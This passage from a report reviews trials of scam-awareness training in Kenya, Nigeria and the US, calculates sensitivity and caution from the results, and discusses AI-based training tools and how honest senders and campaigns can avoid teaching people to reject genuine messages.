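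Everyone first judged four scams and two genuine messages. A random half then saw an animated graphic with tips that Kenyan banks and phone companies commonly give. The tips were to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords. People spent just over a minute on the graphic on average. Everyone then judged the other six messages.

In that second round, people who hadn't seen the tips recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised recognition of scams by 8 percentage points and lowered recognition of genuine messages by 9. Half of the participants earned 10 shillings (about nine US cents) for each right answer, and the tips had almost the same effect among them, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

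The share of all messages that people judged correctly rose by about 2 points, which could be chance. Even that small rise depends on the mix of messages, because each round had twice as many scams as genuine texts:

(4 × 8 − 2 × 9) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3

With equal numbers of scams and real messages, the same changes would have lowered the score by half a point. A campaign that tested its tips only on scams would have reported an 8-point improvement.

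### Calculating sensitivity and caution

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and it is better to calculate sensitivity and caution separately. Let H be the share of scams that people call scams, and let F, the false rejection rate, be the share of genuine messages that they call scams. As before, z converts a share into a standard score.

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

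A c of zero means a person makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. The sign of c is easy to misread because c becomes more negative as people grow warier.

For the Kenyan group without tips, H is 0.69 and F is 0.29:

d′ = 0.496 − (−0.553) ≈ 1.05

c = −½ (0.496 − 0.553) ≈ 0.03

With tips, H is 0.77 and F is 0.38:

d′ = 0.739 − (−0.305) ≈ 1.04

c = −½ (0.739 − 0.305) ≈ −0.22

The tips did not change people's sensitivity but made them warier, much like the invented campaign that made Mrs Hall refuse more calls of both kinds. These figures are approximate because they use group averages. The tips also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.12 on a five-point scale. Their confidence about genuine messages stayed about the same, although they misjudged more of them.

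### When genuine messages carry the warning signs

Two of the four genuine messages in the Kenyan test contained a scam marker. Kubilay and colleagues found that the tips made people more likely to reject those two but had no clear effect on the other two. The tips also helped people spot the one scam without a marker, which suggests that some of the change came from general wariness. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it covers very few messages.

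The rule for odds from the used-car section shows how little these markers were worth. Seven of the eight scams had one, and so did half of the genuine messages:

(7 ÷ 8) ÷ (2 ÷ 4) = 1.75

Seeing a marker therefore multiplied the odds that a message was a scam by only 1.75. If one of the two genuine senders had removed the markers from its message, the factor would have been 3.5 with the same tips. Markers may be more reliable in real inboxes, since the study deliberately used difficult messages. Still, the researchers were surprised to find urgent wording, capital letters and shortened links in several other official texts from banks and from Safaricom, Kenya's biggest phone company.

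The tips did improve sensitivity for people with more than a secondary education and for those who used at least five digital financial services. Less educated participants didn't benefit. A written list may therefore be most helpful to people who could already protect themselves fairly well.

### Longer lessons in Nigeria and at UCLA

A longer lesson might work better than a minute of reading. Byrne and colleagues divided 780 people in northern Nigeria into four equal groups before testing their five-digit codes on them. One group got no lesson and one saw a general warning about fraud. The third learned seven signs of fraud and wrote them down from memory, and the fourth did the same with worked examples, in a session of 25 minutes. Everyone then judged 20 invented scenarios, half of them genuine.

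No lesson improved overall accuracy. The longest one cut the share of genuine scenarios that people recognised by 4.9 percentage points, which is only weak evidence of a real effect. It raised the share of frauds they recognised by 3.2 points, which could easily be chance. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects, but the direction matches the Kenyan result.

The Nigerian lessons would have looked successful on other measures. People felt more confident in their judgements, trusted digital financial services more, and still knew more about the signs of fraud four weeks later. But the lessons had given them no better reason for that added trust, even if greater trust in banking may be welcome.

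*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), a study by psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an interactive version of the lesson. The participants, 106 adults aged 18 to 34 and 108 aged 54 to 81, judged 24 emails, half of them scams. One group then got no training, while a second read a list of warning signs, including wrong addresses, misspellings, urgency and requests to click a link. A third group read the list, typed it out, and clicked on two warning signs in each of three scam emails. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

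The third group, which had practised finding warning signs, recognised 81% of the scams, compared with 67% in the untrained group. But it recognised only 46% of the genuine emails, compared with 63%. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups, while response bias (c) was −0.08 without training, −0.40 after the list and −0.52 after the exercise. The pattern was similar in younger and older participants.

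The exercise also reversed the link between confidence and accuracy on genuine emails. Before it, people were right more often when they felt more confident. After such an exercise, a patient who feels certain that her clinic's email is fake may be more likely to be wrong than one who hesitates.

### Training that improved both kinds of judgement

Two American trials, both funded by the Social Security Administration (SSA), had better results. The SSA runs the US public pension system, and scammers often impersonate it.

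In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) gave some participants six mock messages, three fake and three copied from real Social Security Administration messages, and asked them to guess which were real. Participants could hover over links and open the email headers, which show where a message came from. After each guess, they learned whether the message was real and saw tips about the details that showed it. Other groups read the same tips without the practice, the agency's existing scam warnings, or material about internet addiction. The practice took less than five minutes, and the test came days later, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*.

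The test had seven fakes and five real messages, and 712 people completed it. On average, the group that read about internet addiction mistook 2.24 fakes for real messages and 1.65 real messages for fakes. The trained group made fewer mistakes of both kinds, averaging 1.81 and 1.26. Neither the written tips nor the agency's own warnings made a detectable difference.

The table compares this trial with the others. Its d′ and c values are calculated from group averages, so they differ slightly from the UCLA team's figures, which were calculated person by person.

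| Study and group | Scams called scams (H) | Genuine messages called scams (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, no tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Kenya, tips | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.22 |
| UCLA, no training | 67% | 37% | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| UCLA, interactive exercise | 81% | 54% | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| First US trial, unrelated reading | 68% | 33% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| First US trial, practice with feedback | 74% | 25% | 1.32 | 0.01 |

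The American training improved people's ability to tell genuine messages from scams (sensitivity) by about 0.4 and left their caution unchanged. One of the largest improvements was on a genuine Social Security Administration email about replacing a Social Security card, which 64% of the untrained group and 85% of the trained group judged correctly.

Training helped mostly with email, the medium of five of the six practice messages. Trained people did no better on text messages, where they couldn't inspect headers or hover over links, and their small gain on letters could be due to chance. Neither US trial tested phone calls, so they don't show that practice would help Mrs Hall judge the clinic's AI agent.

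### How long the gain lasted

The second trial measured how quickly the training wore off. DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2022), in *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration*, trained people on eight practice items, five of them genuine, then tested them on ten new ones, half genuine. One nationally representative sample took the test right after the training, and another took it after a median of 19 days.

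| Improvement over a group that read about trusting the government | Straight after training | After about 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scams recognised | 12.8 points | 4.85 points |
| Genuine messages recognised | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |

The ability to spot scams fell by more than half in under three weeks, while the smaller improvement in recognizing genuine messages lasted. The second result matters more to an honest sender, although three weeks is a short time over which to test memory.

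Unexpectedly, people in this trial who had just read written tips falsely rejected fewer genuine messages than the control group, by about 6 points, but the benefit had gone by the delayed test. *What does trust have to do with it?* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that the tips also improved recognition of scams at first. So written advice doesn't always make people warier, but in this trial its effects didn't last.

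People who had lost money to a scam were no more likely than others to reject genuine messages. The researchers had expected them to be, and the result makes it less likely that past losses alone explain why people refuse help.

Letters were the hardest items to judge in the second trial, which matters to the clinic because its invitation starts with a letter. The control group judged 54% of them correctly, and practice on emails and websites didn't help. But the test included only two letters, and participants couldn't compare them with older post from the same sender or ring a number they already had. Mrs Hall can do both, and the clinic shouldn't assume that a letter will convince her without those checks.

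### Why the results differ

No trial has changed one component at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The UCLA team modelled its study on Robb and Wendel's work but got a different result, which at least narrows the possible explanations.

The most obvious difference is that the American trainees practised on genuine messages as well as scams, while the UCLA exercise showed only scams. Someone who studies three scams that all contain links learns that scams have links, but not how many genuine emails have them too. People who saw real and fake messages side by side could learn which features distinguish them.

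Feedback probably helped as well. The American trainees had to answer and then learned whether they were right. The UCLA participants had to find warning signs in emails they already knew were scams, so the exercise never corrected anyone who was too suspicious. In Kenya, nobody learned how they had done until the survey was over.

The kind of rule people are taught also matters. An email's domain is a better guide than misspellings or an urgent tone, which genuine messages can also contain. One practice scam in the second US trial copied an Amazon page under an address ending in ".com.tv", and a scammer can't move that page to Amazon's real domain without breaking into the company. By Spence's rule, a lesson can raise sensitivity only if it points people to something that scammers find hard to copy. The Kenyan participants saw pictures of text messages, which contain far less of this kind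 of evidence.

In the first US trial, however, reading the same tips without practice had no measurable effect. The advantage of practice may be smaller in daily life, because participants saw similar screens in the training and the test and were told to look for fakes in both.

### Practising with an AI

Giving learners feedback on realistic examples used to require someone to write every example in advance. Language models can now play the scammer and respond to whatever the learner does.

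In *ScamPilot*, Hoffman, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a program in which one AI plays a scammer and another plays the target. The learner advises the target, and a feedback agent explains whether the advice helped. In one version, the learner must also answer a quiz question correctly before giving each piece of advice. The researchers assigned 150 Americans to this version, the quiz alone, giving advice alone, or watching an unrelated conversation, then showed them 12 new conversations, half of them genuine.

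The combined version raised scam recognition by 8% compared with the unrelated conversation, and scores for genuine conversations didn't fall significantly. But a typical group had fewer than 40 people, so a moderate drop in those scores could easily have gone undetected. Participants were also tested right after the training, when effects were largest in the American trials. ScamPilot is promising, but we don't yet know whether it avoids the problem seen in Kenya and at UCLA.

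*ImmuniFraug* (2026) lets students talk to a simulated scammer, but it measures awareness of fraud, which people can gain without getting better at recognising genuine messages. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) gives people AI help while they judge messages, and reports that it improved their detection of scams, especially fake job adverts. This kind of help has an advantage over training because people don't have to remember a lesson for 19 days.

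A warning during the contact may not be enough, though. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared people who got a single warning during a simulated scam call with people who got none, 30 in each group. The warned group was more suspicious by a quarter of a standard deviation, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The paper concludes that one warning is too weak for a long, well-planned scam, but the trial was too small to show whether the warning was useless or moderately useful.

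Short warnings seem to work better on AI agents than on people. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents that shop and fill in forms on both honest and fraudulent websites. Telling them to "check before you pay or share details" raised their detection of scams by 25 points and reduced the tasks they completed on honest sites by only 3. The agents already identified 97% of the scam sites when researchers asked them directly, so the warning may mainly have prompted them to use what they knew. The Kenyan participants had no such unused ability. If people start letting AI assistants screen their messages, warning the assistant could lead to fewer rejections of honest messages than warning its owner.

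### When extra caution is worth its price

Alberts and colleagues welcome the shift towards caution. They argue that rejecting a genuine email does much less harm than falling for a scam, just as missing a weapon at airport security is far worse than searching an innocent bag. Kubilay and colleagues are more guarded, saying that tips could still make people better off if avoiding genuine messages does relatively little harm.

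The airport comparison leaves out what happens after the alarm. A guard who stops a harmless bag opens it, finds nothing and hands it back within five minutes. If Mrs Hall deletes a real invitation because she thinks it is a scam, nobody else checks it. She can correct the mistake only by checking with the clinic, and a list of scam markers doesn't include that step.

The price of caution also depends on what she receives. Suppose that in a year she gets 100 scams and 20 genuine messages, and that believing a scam costs $3 on average, because most people who believe one lose nothing. Applying the Kenyan figures, the tips would lead her to believe 8 fewer scams, which saves $24, and to refuse 1.8 more genuine messages. They would be worth having unless each refusal cost her more than about $13:

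$24 ÷ 1.8 ≈ $13

Now suppose she gets 20 scams and 100 genuine messages. The tips would save her $4.80 but make her refuse 9 more genuine messages, so they would do more harm than good if each refusal cost more than 53 cents. The same poster could help someone who gets many scams and harm a hospital patient who gets a genuine message every few days.

Rare but harmful refusals also get lost in averages. Someone who ignores a real parcel notice may have to go to the depot. Most people who ignore a cancer screening offer come to no harm, but a few are diagnosed with cancer later than they would have been.

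People turn away the least real help when they are wary of certain requests instead of all contact from strangers. If Mrs Hall never reads out a passcode or pays a caller, she can still answer the phone, hear about the kit and accept it. She loses no real help by following this rule as long as honest senders never make those requests, which is one more reason for the clinic to ask for so little.

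### Rules that honest callers break

Many warnings are short and absolute because people remember them better that way. "Never trust caller ID" is sound advice if it means that the number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling. But it leaves out what to do next, and people may reasonably take it to mean that they shouldn't answer, even though clinics, banks and some public agencies do need to call them.

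People also apply rules about one organisation to others. The IRS, the American tax agency, has a policy of never contacting taxpayers first online or by phone, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*. A taxpayer who turns that into "the government never phones" will hang up on agencies that do. The second US trial included a genuine SSA letter telling people to expect a call from the Medicare office, which deals with health insurance for older Americans.

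| Blanket advice | Genuine contact that it would reject | Narrower advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never trust caller ID | A clinic's call, if people take it to mean "don't answer" | The number proves nothing. To check a call, ring the number on your letters |
| The government never phones | The Medicare call announced by letter | The IRS won't phone you first |
| Never open a link in a message | A health service's booking invitation | Go to the organisation's website yourself |
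| Hang up on AI voices | Every AI agent that admits what it is, as EU law requires | Don't give any caller, human or AI, a passcode or a payment |

Narrower warnings are longer and need upkeep. One message in the Kenyan campaign said that Safaricom would text customers only from the names "MPESA" and "Safaricom". A customer can apply that rule without judging the spelling in a text, but it fails as soon as the company adds a third name without telling her. It also relies on the phone companies to stop scammers from using the two real names.

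### What campaigns and senders should agree on

Campaigns and honest senders need to settle the warning rules and sending practices together, because a campaign has to know what honest senders do to write narrow rules, and senders have to know which scam markers it will publish so they can avoid them. A regulator that already keeps a register of sender names could convene them, since it knows which organisations send the most messages.

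Before publishing a scam marker, the campaign should collect a few hundred recent genuine messages from hospitals, banks and public agencies, and count how many contain it. If half do, as in the Kenyan test, either the marker or the messages have to change. Senders should agree on a short list of things they will never ask for in unsolicited contact, such as passcodes and bank transfers. They should also tell the campaign before they change a number or a sender name.

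Senders will find faults in their own messages. Oakley, Sayer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Web Links Used in Digital Vaccination Invitations to Raise Trust*, tested a real booking link that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had used for Covid vaccinations. It contained a supplier's name, the word "thirdparty" and a string of random characters. In the first of three online experiments, with 569 people, only 36% of those who saw this link in an email realised it belonged to the NHS. Among those who saw a link made up of the words "vaccine booking" and the NHS's own domain, 92% did, and this group trusted the email more.

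A shortened link didn't raise trust. Hiding the address behind the words "book here" did, but a clinic should be wary of that result, because a scammer can hide his own address the same way. The clear link uses a domain that only the NHS can use, although a scammer could register one that looks similar. The experiments included no fake messages, so they can't show whether people would have caught one.

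The campaign should show genuine messages beside scams, explain how to tell each pair apart, and end by telling people to check independently when in doubt. An online quiz that shows people after each answer whether they were right would be closer to the training that worked than a poster would. Because the improvement in spotting scams had more than halved after 19 days, people will need to repeat the quiz, perhaps in the weeks before a screening programme sends out its invitations.

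The agency can test a warning cheaply before launching it. It can show the warning to a random half of a survey panel, ask everyone to judge the same mix of scams and genuine messages, and calculate d′ and c for each half. Detecting a fall as large as the Kenyan one, from 71% to 62% of genuine messages recognised, would take about 430 people in each group if each judges one genuine message, by the formula used earlier for the clinic's trial. If c is more negative in the warned half and d′ is no higher, the agency should rewrite the warning. It should also test a second panel a few weeks after the warning, to check that the effect lasts.
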